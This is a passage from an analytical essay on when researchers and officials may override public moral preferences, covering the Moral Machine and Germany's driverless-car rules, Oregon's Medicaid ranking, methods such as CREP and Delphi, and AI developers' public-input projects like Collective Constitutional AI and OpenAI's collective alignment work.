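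This argument explains why age might be treated differently from numbers. Any road user could end up in the larger or the smaller group, so sparing the larger group can lower everyone's risk, whereas sparing the young lowers a child's risk by raising a pensioner's. A supporter of the public's preference could reply that every pensioner was once a child, so people who live with such cars all their lives would be protected when they had the most life to lose. This reply is serious, but it offers nothing to people who are already old when the cars arrive. There is no equivalent reply for gender, and a homeless person who dies in an executive's place may never have been the one protected.

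The commission did not accept everything its own argument implied. It refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and its members disagreed about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save.

In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 Germany added provisions on driverless vehicles to its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. They require a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not give further weight to personal features. The manufacturer must declare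 that the vehicle meets these conditions, which began as the commission's advice, before the federal motor transport authority will issue an operating permit. The provision does not mention the number of people at risk, so it leaves open the question the commission could not agree on.

### What the researchers told policymakers

Awad and colleagues noted that Germany's rule against discriminating by personal features "clearly clashes" with the strong public preference for sparing the young. They did not ask Germany to change the rule, and wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion. But they said policymakers who give children no special status should be ready to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices a child.

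On this account, the main reason for consulting the public is practical. Ethicists could agree on how cars should behave, but their work would be useless if people refused to buy the cars or share the road with them. The survey then serves as a forecast of what people will tolerate, rather than as a vote or as evidence about what is right.

*Machine Ethics*, an article critical of the project, objects that ethics is not a matter of imitating the majority. It argues that parents would be indignant if a government put "boys and girls must imitate the majority" into the school curriculum. This is a good objection to programming cars with the survey averages, but it applies only partly to Awad and colleagues, who explicitly leave policymakers free to reject those averages. It applies more to their hope that communities will decide what they believe to be right and that machines will then follow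 these preferences without fail.

The forecast also goes beyond what the game measured. Players chose between two deaths in each dilemma, but they weren't asked whether a law that ignores age would outrage them.

### Forced choice and equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a wish for equal treatment, because each dilemma required people to favour one group or the other. In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about how to program driverless cars. Half of the questionnaires offered two answers, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The others added a third option, treating the lives of both groups equally.

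When participants had only two answers to choose from, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. When other participants could choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it.

Such different results can both be accurate. Let *e* be the share of people who would prefer a feature to be ignored, *t* the share of these people who lean towards the favoured group when they have to choose, and *f* the share of everyone else who favour that group. A forced choice then yields

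share choosing the favoured group = *e* · *t* + (1 − *e*) · *f*.

The survey reports only the total. If 75% spare the young, it could mean that nobody wants age ignored and three quarters prefer to save the young (*e* = 0, *f* = 0.75). It could also mean that everybody wants age ignored, but three quarters lean towards the young when forced to choose (*e* = 1, *t* = 0.75). A rule against considering age would be unpopular in the first population, while everyone in the second would support it.

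The figures for gender suggest that *t* can be far from one half. If the 97.9% who wanted equal treatment had tossed a coin when forced to choose, no more than about 51% of answers would have favoured women. The actual figure was 87.7%, so most people who want a car to ignore gender seem to save the woman when forced to choose. That preference is real, but they would rather the car treated men and women equally. A government would therefore misread nearly everyone if it took the forced choices as a demand for cars that spare women.

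Bigman and Gray add that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues say in their published answer, *Reply to*, that their visitors did have a way to treat people equally. The options in each dilemma differed in at least two respects, so someone who thought age shouldn't count could decide on another basis, for instance by always letting the car go straight on. If millions of visitors had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared.

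This reply shows that the preference for the young was not purely an artefact, but the artefact could still be large. Suppose that everybody who wanted age ignored did so perfectly, so that *t* is 0.5, and that everybody else always spared the young. The observed 74.5% would then require *e* to be 0.51. Even on the most favourable reading of how visitors played, the result is compatible with a bare majority for ignoring age. The majority could have been larger if some of those who wanted age ignored leaned towards the child anyway.

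Awad and colleagues have a stronger point about wording. The first two answers in Bigman and Gray's questionnaire mention killing, while the option of treating lives "equally" sounds entirely pleasant. One could describe the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's second study used a more neutral description, that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for ignoring the feature was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The second study also used a different, all-American panel, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

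A majority still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness, status and age. The exception was jaywalking, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. It is the only personal feature in the study that people choose, and respondents may have thought jaywalkers had accepted the risk.

In a third study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considers only the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also considers people's age, gender and status. A participant who wanted children to be spared but did not want gender or status considered would probably have chosen the first car, so this result is weak evidence about people's views on age.

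### Age is the difficult case

In their reply, Awad and colleagues also reported previously unpublished data from 585,531 visitors. After a session, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could express a preference for equal treatment by leaving it in the middle or moving it back there. Equality was the most common setting for gender and fitness but not for age, where the settings clearly leaned towards the young.

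Social status was the only feature on which the sliders clearly contradicted the dilemmas. People's choices favoured higher-status characters, but their most common slider setting was equality. Awad and colleagues think the choices may show an implicit bias that the same people would be unhappy to see built into a car. Such evidence is helpful for correcting a record because the reason to discount respondents' choices comes from their own stated view rather than an outside principle.

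The sliders' starting positions may have influenced people's answers. The program estimated each position from the visitor's earlier choices, so people who had saved children in forced choices began with a slider set towards the young. Over 99% of visitors moved at least one slider, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only sliders that people had moved. But visitors may still have adjusted too little from the starting position, or wanted to appear consistent with their 13 earlier decisions.

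In a later study, *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) question what "equally" means. They distinguish impartiality from the rule a car should follow. Their definition comes from Bernard Gert, the philosopher whose principles went into the Delphi hybrid. In his sense, a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration, such as the victims' gender, does not influence it. The definition rules out some considerations without determining where the car should steer. If a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man, a car that always stays on course will kill the woman. That choice is impartial, but it does not give the two an equal chance of surviving, as a coin toss would.

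The choice of rule can also matter more than the ban on considering personal features. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and can save either one by swerving. A rule of staying on course would kill both. A random choice among all three options would kill both a third of the time. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the car should first rule out staying on course, because that causes an unnecessary death, and then choose at random whether to save the mother or the child. The German statute forbids weighting by personal features but doesn't specify how to choose between two individuals.

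Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about choices between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. The impartial option was always a specific procedure: staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was the most popular, with 76% choosing it over saving a particular person, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation. The table compares the studies.

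| Feature | Group favoured in the Moral Machine | Most common slider setting | Would ignore the feature, Bigman and Gray's second study | Chose an impartial procedure, Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | Equal | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | Higher status | Equal | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | The young | Towards the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |

For gender and status, public preferences match the German rule once people can say that the feature shouldn't count. For age, whether they match depends on the method. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% wanted young and old treated equally, nearly twice the share that chose an impartial procedure in the 2025 study. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the wording explains the difference, since "equally" lets people imagine whatever they find fair, while "alternate between running over the child and running over the elderly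 person" names a specific procedure. Their sample was small, and most of the evidence comes from Western countries, so none of these percentages establishes the public's true view.

People may not have a single true view to find. Awad and colleagues accept that the two methods may draw out different parts of preferences that people have not yet settled. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) found across seven studies that people's decisions changed with how they made them and the perspective from which they considered the crash.

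Still, a large minority and possibly a majority would have a car spare a child even when they are free to say otherwise. The German rule conflicts with their preference, so its defenders have to rely on the argument against imposing extra risk on anyone because of what they are. Someone who thinks a child has more to lose will find that argument weaker for age than for gender.

In practice, people may lose less by following the rule than the dilemmas suggest. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew for certain who everybody was and who would die. The commission wrote in 2017 that cars could not yet assess accidents reliably enough to compare different harms in this way. A car that guessed people's ages from camera images would also mistake some younger adults for pensioners, and some of them would die as a result.

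### Oregon asks about health and gets a ranking of treatments

Unlike the Moral Machine, which never controlled a car, Oregon's survey became part of a formula for spending public money. In 1989 the state legislature decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line. To afford this, the state would pay for fewer treatments. A commission of doctors, other health workers and members of the public would rank treatments, and the legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

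The commission needed a way to compare treatments as different as filling teeth and removing an appendix. It had interviewers telephone about a thousand Oregonians and ask them to rate symptoms and limitations, such as being unable to get about without a wheelchair, on a scale where 0 was as bad as death and 100 was good health. Doctors estimated how likely patients were to end up in each state with and without a treatment. In simplified form, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first ranking used

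cost per unit of benefit = cost / ((rating with treatment − rating without) × years the benefit lasts).

The formula ranked treatments with the lowest cost per unit first. This led to results that few people could accept, such as placing tooth capping above surgery for appendicitis, even though appendicitis can kill.

Suppose, as an invented example, that capping a tooth costs $50 and improves a patient's health by 0.05 for five years, a benefit of 0.25 units. An emergency operation costs $6,000 and saves a life rated at 0.8 for 30 years, a benefit of 24 units. The operation does 96 times as much good but costs 120 times as much, so the tooth ranks first, at $200 per unit against $250 for the operation. This ranking is correct in terms of total health per dollar, since $6,000 would cap 120 teeth and produce 30 units instead of 24.

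The commissioners withdrew the list. They sorted treatments into broad categories, put those that prevent death and lead to full recovery near the top, and then moved individual items by hand where the order still seemed unreasonable. The physician David Hadorn argued in 1991 that the original formula conflicted with the "rule of rescue", people's sense that they must save an identifiable person in danger of dying if they can. The commissioners had let considered judgments about cases override a general principle. They still used the survey ratings to compare the benefits of treatments within a category.

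### Why the federal government refused

The new list had 709 entries, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587. Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way. In August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused, saying the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. His department objected that the ranking rested in large part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's, and that the telephone survey had quantified stereotypes about disability.

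None of the people on the telephone had said any such thing. They had rated health states, and a person may think that using a wheelchair is worse than walking without thinking that wheelchair users should be last in line for surgery. The formula supplied the connection. Suppose that the survey gives life in a wheelchair a rating of 0.6 and good health a rating of 1, and consider three invented treatments that differ only in their effects:

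| Treatment | Without it | With it | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Death (0) | Full recovery (1) | 1.0 |
| B | Death (0) | Survival in a wheelchair (0.6) | 0.6 |
| C | Life in a wheelchair (0.6) | Full recovery (1) | 0.4 |

Patients who need B rank below those who need A because they will survive with a disability. If the public had rated life in a wheelchair at 0.3, B would have fallen further, but C would have risen to 0.7, so the low rating would have helped people with curable disabilities. Oregon ranked treatments, not individuals, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same priority as anyone else with appendicitis. The people at risk were those whose conditions typically allow only partial recovery.

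The department's complaint contains two objections that call for different corrections. The first is that the ratings were inaccurate. People who have never lived with a disability often imagine it to be worse than disabled people report, and a survey could reduce this error by informing respondents or by asking people who have the condition. The second is that even accurate ratings should not determine whose life to save. Meeting this objection requires a constraint on how officials use the ratings, because even with better data, B ranks below A whenever the rating for life in a wheelchair is below 1.

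The federal government also objected that Oregon had ranked liver transplants for cirrhosis caused by alcohol far below the same operation for other cirrhosis, because alcoholism can count as a disability under the act. The same law would have constrained the imaginary hospital committee choosing between a drinker and a non-drinker for one liver, whatever equilibrium its members had reached.

Oregon's supporters thought the department had misread the statute, and that a state trying to cover more poor people had to compare the benefits of treatments somehow. The state nevertheless removed the telephone ratings. It ranked treatments mainly by how well they prevented death, and the commissioners kept adjusting the order by their own judgment. Federal officials also had it drop a criterion favouring treatments that leave patients free of symptoms, because this too put people with lasting disabilities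 at a disadvantage. The new Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993.

With the ratings removed, ranking by deaths prevented puts A and B level, as the disability argument requires, but it gives C no credit for making people able to walk, because C prevents no deaths. The commissioners could move such treatments up by hand, but then the ranking depended more on their discretion and less on what the public had said.

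The state could have made a narrower correction by counting every life saved as a gain of 1, whatever the patient's health afterwards, and keeping the ratings for treatments that don't affect survival. B would then equal A, and C would still get 0.4. But if two treatments for the same patients both save their lives and only one prevents paralysis, the formula would rate them equally, though almost any patient would choose the one that prevents paralysis. The state could allow for this by comparing treatments for the same condition separately from the ranking across conditions.

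### How the two conflicts differ

| | Driverless cars in Germany | Treatments in Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| What people were asked | Which of two groups a car should spare | How good or bad various states of health are |
| What the rule protected | Road users, from ranking lower because of age, gender or health | Disabled patients, from ranking lower because of their disability |
| Basis of the rule | Expert judgment informed by constitutional law, then a statute | A federal statute, as the health department interpreted it |
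| Use the data kept | A forecast of what the public will accept | None for the ratings in the final ranking |

In Germany the experts wrote their rule before the Moral Machine results appeared, and no official procedure required them to use a survey. The data could keep a modest role because no decision depended on them. If the forecast is right, the government knows it must explain why its cars treat a child and a pensioner alike, and it can leave gender and status out of the explanation. In Oregon the ratings determined part of the order in which the state would pay for treatments, so the health department could not accept them as mere information.

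The apparent conflicts also arose at different points. Respondents to the Moral Machine gave moral verdicts, but they weren't offered the answer that many of them would have preferred. In Oregon, respondents never gave a verdict on who should get treatment, and officials used a formula to infer one from their ratings. A researcher can check for the first problem by letting respondents choose to ignore a feature and explaining the consequences of that choice. To check for the second, Oregon officials could have told respondents that their ratings put treatment B below treatment A and asked whether they wanted that ranking. If respondents had said no, the disability law would not have been overruling a public preference. If they had said yes, the law would still have forbidden the ranking, and officials would have known that they were overruling the public and not just repairing a formula.

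## Who is entitled to choose the constraints?

The officials who overruled public preferences in Germany and Oregon at least held public office, whereas nobody had appointed the Delphi researchers to add Gert's rules or to grade the model against a human-rights declaration. A critic can object that any such correction replaces the crowd's opinions with the researchers'.

Researchers need to justify their choice of constraints even if they change few verdicts. If a constraint reverses 8% of the verdicts in a record, that 8% may include many of the hard cases, which are mostly what people consult a record about. Researchers who can reverse any verdict are also partly responsible for the ones they leave alone, just as a censor who cuts three pages from a novel has approved the rest. Their choice is easier to defend if they commit to a rule before they see the verdicts and can't waive it when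 they dislike the result, but they still have to explain what gives the rule its authority.

Anyone who defends a constraint has to show both that it is probably right and that the people imposing it are entitled to do so. A passer-by in ancient Rome who knew that abandoning infants was wrong could pick up an abandoned baby, but that knowledge didn't entitle the passer-by to fine the father. Conversely, a legislature can have the authority to pass a law that turns out to be mistaken.

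### Moral theory and expertise

Much moral progress seems to have come from people whose reasoning led them to reject common opinion. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, use this to argue for relying on moral theory, giving the emancipation of women and the abolition of the slave trade as examples. The bioethicist John Harris similarly called the Moral Machine work "useless" and thought it outrageous to let people's preferences decide whom a car should kill.

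Moral theorists disagree. In the Switch version of the trolley problem, utilitarians require the bystander to divert the trolley and some deontologists forbid it. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which would give each of the six people a 50% chance of survival. A government that wants expert advice can therefore pick an expert who already agrees with it. Theories also rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions about cases, and question order affects those intuitions about as much as it affects other people's. Savulescu and colleagues warn against replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

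Those who think moral experts should choose the constraints can limit themselves to points on which the main moral theories agree, such as that a hospital should not rank patients by race. This would justify constraints against gross prejudice, but it would not help a committee decide between a drinker and a non-drinker. Agreement among experts also shows at most that a constraint is right, not that experts are entitled to choose it. People accept engineers' authority over bridges partly because collapses expose bad engineering, and no comparably visible failure exposes bad moral philosophy.

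### Law and human-rights documents

A researcher who takes a constraint from the law did not invent it. Critics can read it, and it binds the researcher too. A researcher who takes one from a human-rights document can also claim that it has wide agreement. In 1948, 48 states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, eight abstained and none voted against.

When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. In 1947, the board of the American Anthropological Association had asked how such a declaration could avoid being a statement of Western values. Defenders point out that the drafters came from several continents. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the first article. Many countries also wrote similar rights into their constitutions after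 independence.

The content of past laws is harder to defend. A Roman researcher who looked for constraints in the law of the year 300 would have found no ban on exposing infants. People can criticize and amend modern laws, which is a good reason to obey an imperfect law while campaigning against it, but a weaker reason to think that today's law contains the right constraints.

People who interpret a law or broad principle also make part of the moral choice, even if somebody else wrote it. The Universal Declaration gives everyone a right to life, but that doesn't settle which of two pedestrians a car should hit. Federal officials and Oregon's supporters disagreed about what the same disability law required.

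### The public's own general principles

Researchers could instead correct people's verdicts using principles that the same people accept. For example, most visitors to the Moral Machine spared characters of higher status, but the slider setting they chose most often treated status as irrelevant. Researchers could therefore cite the visitors' own views to justify a correction that ignores status.

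This approach has a surprising difficulty, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied under the name "discursive dilemma". Suppose that a public divides into three equal groups over the hospital's drinker:

| Group | People should bear the costs of their free choices | Heavy drinking is a free choice | The drinker should wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
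| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Last third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds of the public accept the principle, and two thirds think it applies to drinkers, yet two thirds oppose making the drinker wait. No individual has made a mistake, because the contradiction appears only when someone adds up the answers. A researcher might still conclude from the totals that the public has failed to follow its own principle, and correct the verdict.

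When individuals contradict themselves, as many visitors to the Moral Machine apparently did, we can show them the conflict and ask which view they would give up. Nobody in the table contradicts themselves, so the hospital has to decide whether to follow the majorities on principles or the majorities on cases. Following the principles gives the hospital reasons it can apply to the next patient, but following the majorities on cases overrules fewer people about the current one.

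Popular principles can also be bad. Most Romans would probably have agreed that the head of a household decides who joins it. Savulescu and colleagues accept that a policy is more legitimate when it draws on widely shared principles, but they warn that choosing principles by popularity alone would let pernicious views back in.

### A fair political procedure

The families of the drinker and the non-drinker may never agree about who should get the liver. They might still agree that no relative should vote, that the committee should hear both sides, and that it should apply the same rule to the next patient. People can sometimes accept a decision they disagree with because of how it was made.

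In a 2025 paper on the fair treatment of claims, the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply a similar idea to AI. Some developers say a system should do what its user intends, or be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both formulas give too little guidance when a system affects people with conflicting claims. They also think neither formula justifies the system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable. They propose that developers align AI with principles that result from fair processes.

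But people also disagree about which processes are fair. If everyone has an equal vote on kidney policy, healthy taxpayers will far outnumber patients, but giving patients more votes requires a judgment about whose interests matter most. A developer who designs the process can influence the result without changing any answers. Gabriel and Keeling could reply that people need to agree on much less than before. The two families can exclude relatives from the vote without settling whether drinkers are responsible for their drinking. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help those who can't take part at all. A Roman assembly could have followed fair rules and still left infants unrepresented, unless someone had first decided that they needed a representative.

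A simple vote has other weaknesses. *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* (Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu) compares referendums with CREP, using personal responsibility for health as the test case. Referendums seem legitimate because the public votes directly, but they often give coarse results that leave out people's reasons. A vote that drinkers should wait, for instance, wouldn't tell a hospital whether to make an exception for someone who stopped drinking ten years ago. Majorities can also exploit minorities, which is why most democracies protect some rights from ordinary votes. Voting then depends on constraints that the current majority did not choose.

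### How Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice works

Since each source of authority has gaps, it makes sense to combine them. Savulescu and colleagues designed CREP for this purpose. It adapts Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium to public policy and has four stages:

1. Policymakers collect data on what large numbers of people think about a particular issue, and may add citizens' juries or assemblies.
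2. They screen the data for unreliable answers.
3. A group of deliberators, who can include ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, compares the remaining preferences with several moral theories, as well as with existing principles and guidelines.
4. The group recommends a policy, which then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

The screening draws on Rawls's idea of considered judgments. Answers should stay the same despite irrelevant changes in order and wording. Respondents should understand the case and have time to reflect, and the sample should represent the whole population.

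Savulescu and colleagues would also check what people say against what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The two groups of women may differ, because those who would continue the pregnancy anyway have less reason to take the test. Behaviour can also be a poor guide to moral judgment, since people often do things they think are wrong.

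Driverless cars illustrate this difficulty. In an earlier survey that Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a scale of willingness to buy, they rated a car that protects its passengers at 50 and one that would sacrifice them at 19. Savulescu and colleagues respond that governments may need to require the more ethical car, rather than lowering their estimate of how much people value saving lives. This seems sensible, but it means that people's reluctance to buy what they say they prefer isn't always evidence against their stated preference.

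At the third stage, the deliberators are supposed to look for coherence among the public's intuitions, not their own. They could compare these intuitions with the most popular principles or with the theories that philosophers take most seriously after decades of criticism. Savulescu and colleagues favour the philosophers' theories but add that a policy would lose some legitimacy if it relied on theories with no connection to public opinion.

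They then apply the method to four preferences, three from the Moral Machine and one about disability from a separate study. In their Kantian theory, human dignity rules out trading some people's rights for others' good, as in the German rule. Their contractualist theory is based on what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be.

| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
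|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, if read strictly | For | For | Strong claim to become policy |
| Spare the young | Against | For | For, at least when the age gap is large | Possibly relevant, needs more deliberation |
| Spare women | Against | Against | Against | Dismiss |
| Spare people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how far the disability reduces well-being | Only for very severe disabilities | Unsettled without better evidence |

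Under this method, deliberators count how many theories support each preference and needn't revise the theories themselves. They do this on the assumption that a policy with several independent justifications is better supported and acceptable to more people. They dismiss a preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, no matter how popular it is. A popular preference that several theories support has a strong claim to become policy.

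When the theories disagree, Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for resolving the disagreement. They suggest that deliberators could give more weight to the theories that better reflect public views. Public opinion would therefore have the most influence where philosophers reasonably disagree.

The answer depends on how someone counts the theories. Two of the three support saving more people. If the deliberators replaced contractualism with a second theory that forbids trading one life against another, two of the three would oppose it. Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite a study in which people who didn't know their own position made choices much like a utilitarian's. Support from both theories may then be closer to one justification than to two. (On saving more people, at least, public opinion is lopsided. In one study they describe, 107 of 109 participants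 chose to save five people over one, and only two chose to toss a coin.)

Savulescu and colleagues judge the Moral Machine's results to be robust, partly because the pattern of answers was similar across ages, incomes and politics, and whether the scenarios were shown as pictures or text. They then dismiss the preference for sparing women because every theory rejects it. But Bigman and Gray found that nearly everyone wanted cars to ignore gender when they could choose that answer. CREP got the right result on gender, but it did so by overruling a preference that most people may not have had, a serious problem that the screening for robustness missed.

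Governments have begun to take an interest in the method. Savulescu helps to lead CREST-SG, a national bioethics programme in Singapore whose full name includes "Collective Reflective Equilibrium" (job notice, Bauer 2026). The programme covers subjects including pandemics, precision medicine and AI.

### Letting participants help write the norms

In CREP, most members of the public contribute before the main deliberation and don't decide what follows from their answers. Some researchers in healthcare ethics give participants a role in the normative stage too, using a consensus technique called the Delphi method (unrelated to the AI model Delphi).

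The organizers show participants short cases and ask what ought to happen and why. They send back an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the participants answer again. The rounds continue until opinions settle or agreement reaches a level the organizers set beforehand. Participants can use the process to draft guidance on how a general principle applies in practice.

Suppose that nurses, surgeons, former patients and relatives discuss who should receive the hospital's donor liver. A former patient might propose that past drinking should count only to the extent that it predicts damage to the new organ. If the others accept this, the hospital has a norm that was not an option in any survey question. The participants would also know what they had agreed to, unlike crowdworkers whose labels are used to build a model.

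The main danger is that people change their answers because they see that they are in the minority. Anonymity makes it easier for a nurse to disagree with a senior surgeon, but it doesn't make the final answers independent. The organizers also keep a good deal of power because they set the level of agreement required. A norm that 75% of participants accept becomes guidance if the threshold is 70% but fails if it is 80%.

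### What AI developers did with public input

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that participants used Polis, an online platform for public deliberation. The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a language model to follow it. This was an early demonstration that members of the public could supply principles for a model as well as verdicts on cases.

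OpenAI took a different approach with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* lists 1,012 people and 18,384 evaluations, or about 18 per person. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking, without reading the Spec.

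OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% doesn't measure support for the Spec alone because, as OpenAI notes, the model had previously learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules.

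OpenAI's researchers used the disagreements to propose changes, partly by hand and partly with another model. The company then decided which to adopt. Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same three main outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | Clarifies the existing rule |
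| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individualized political targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fits OpenAI's intended position, but needs more research and product work |

The refusal of tailored political content is the clearest override. The stated rationale is respectable, since someone comparing four answers to one prompt has little reason to think about millions of targeted messages. OpenAI could have explained that risk to participants and asked them again. If they hadn't changed their minds, the company would have been overruling them rather than correcting their ignorance. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged cases without weighing such trade-offs and that it did not check its final proposals with them.

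It also said that public input was less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the highest-ranking rules are mostly prohibitions that users and developers can't override, such as those against helping to cause catastrophic harm. Other rules are defaults, which users or developers can change. The public therefore has the least influence over the constraints that are hardest to override. The article describes public feedback as one of several inputs. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company approves the final version.

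A company could argue that it may set these rules because it owns the product, just as a newspaper may decide which letters to print. This is a reasonable defence of a rule about the chatbot's tone. It is less convincing for a rule about political targeting, which can affect an election and therefore people who never use the product. Owning the product doesn't give the company authority over those people, though a cautious rule on targeting may well protect them.

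*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a more recent OpenAI project, makes participants' reasons easier to inspect. It provides about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria, were given others, and rated how much each one mattered. The full collection includes conflicting criteria, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say the shorter version often reflects the group's dominant views.

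A procedure for finding compatible criteria can remove the plainest moral claim. In one example, a manager who thinks that women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants favoured a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. Under the shorter version, the model should warn of legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage advertising for men only, but it doesn't have to say that discrimination is wrong. That criterion may have been dropped because it scored too low or because it clashed with the neutral tone.

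Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether scores based on the criteria predicted how people would rank new answers. Individuals comparing two answers preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, which they matched on about 75% of pairs.

### Publishing each override

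Whoever chooses the constraints could keep a public log of every verdict they reverse. Each entry would give the original verdict, how many people supported it, the constraint, why it was applied and who was responsible. Readers could then see whether the hospital that ignored one patient's drinking also ignored another's smoking. Similarly, OpenAI has stated its reason for refusing tailored political content, so outsiders can ask why participants never heard about the risk.

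A log of corrections can't prove that the published reasons were the real ones, or good ones. It also omits the verdicts that nobody reversed. The most important omissions occur when the researchers share a prejudice with the crowd and so see nothing to correct. Publishing the unchanged verdicts too would at least give outsiders a chance to notice the prejudice.

Disclosure is also of limited use to people who can't appeal. A patient who reads why a hospital moved her down the list still needs someone with the power to reverse the decision. Talat and colleagues cite European data-protection law as an example of rules that let citizens challenge some automated decisions.

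### Rerunning the results under rival constraints

A hospital could rank the same transplant patients under several constraints that reasonable people defend. Suppose it compares three rules on 200 pairs of patients from its records. One ignores lifestyle, one considers whether a patient ignored medical warnings, and one considers lifestyle only as a sign of how well the transplant will work. If all three rules rank 180 pairs the same way, the hospital needs to settle who may choose among them for only the other 20.

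Researchers can also vary whose judgments they use. *Jury learning*, a method that Mitchell Gordon presented in a 2025 tutorial, lets a user choose the make-up of an imaginary jury that decides whether a comment is toxic. A model predicts how each juror would respond, draws many juries of the chosen kind and reports the median jury's verdict. In a field evaluation, the juries that participants chose gave a different classification from an ordinary classifier in 14% of cases. These differences were most likely on divisive subjects such as racism and least likely on uncontroversial ones such as weddings or racial slurs. The method can also search for changes to the jury that would reverse a verdict, such as replacing one juror with someone of a different race or political affiliation.

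These reruns show which results depend on who chose the constraints, but not which choice was right. Agreement between rival choices is reassuring only if the rivals are different enough. For example, three Roman officials could have tested rules that gave the decision about a newborn to the father, the grandfather or both parents, and in many cases all three rules would have allowed the family to leave the child outdoors. The jurors' judgments are also predicted by a model, which may be less accurate for groups that rarely appear in its data.

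### Testing a procedure on past moral errors

A procedure for choosing constraints can also be tested on past cases where most people now think the majority was wrong. The test must use only the opinions, theories and laws available at the time, since modern principles would make the error easy to catch.

CREP would probably have failed to rule out infant exposure in ancient Rome. The Stoics opposed the practice, but Plato and Aristotle had both described well-run states in which some infants would not be reared. Because respected theories disagreed, CREP would have given more influence to public opinion, which accepted the practice. A procedure that let any serious objection from a major theory block the practice would have done better.

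Experts and the law can be wrong about the same moral question. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilize institutionalized people it judged mentally unfit. Many scientists and doctors supported such laws at the time. A researcher who looked to either experts or the law for a constraint would have found support for the policy.

It isn't enough to count the past errors that a procedure would have caught. A rule that reversed every majority judgment would catch them all. Let *e* be the share of majority judgments that are wrong, *s* the share of these that the procedure corrects, and *f* the share of correct judgments that it wrongly reverses. When there are two possible answers, the procedure makes the record more accurate only if

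*e* · *s* > (1 − *e*) · *f*.

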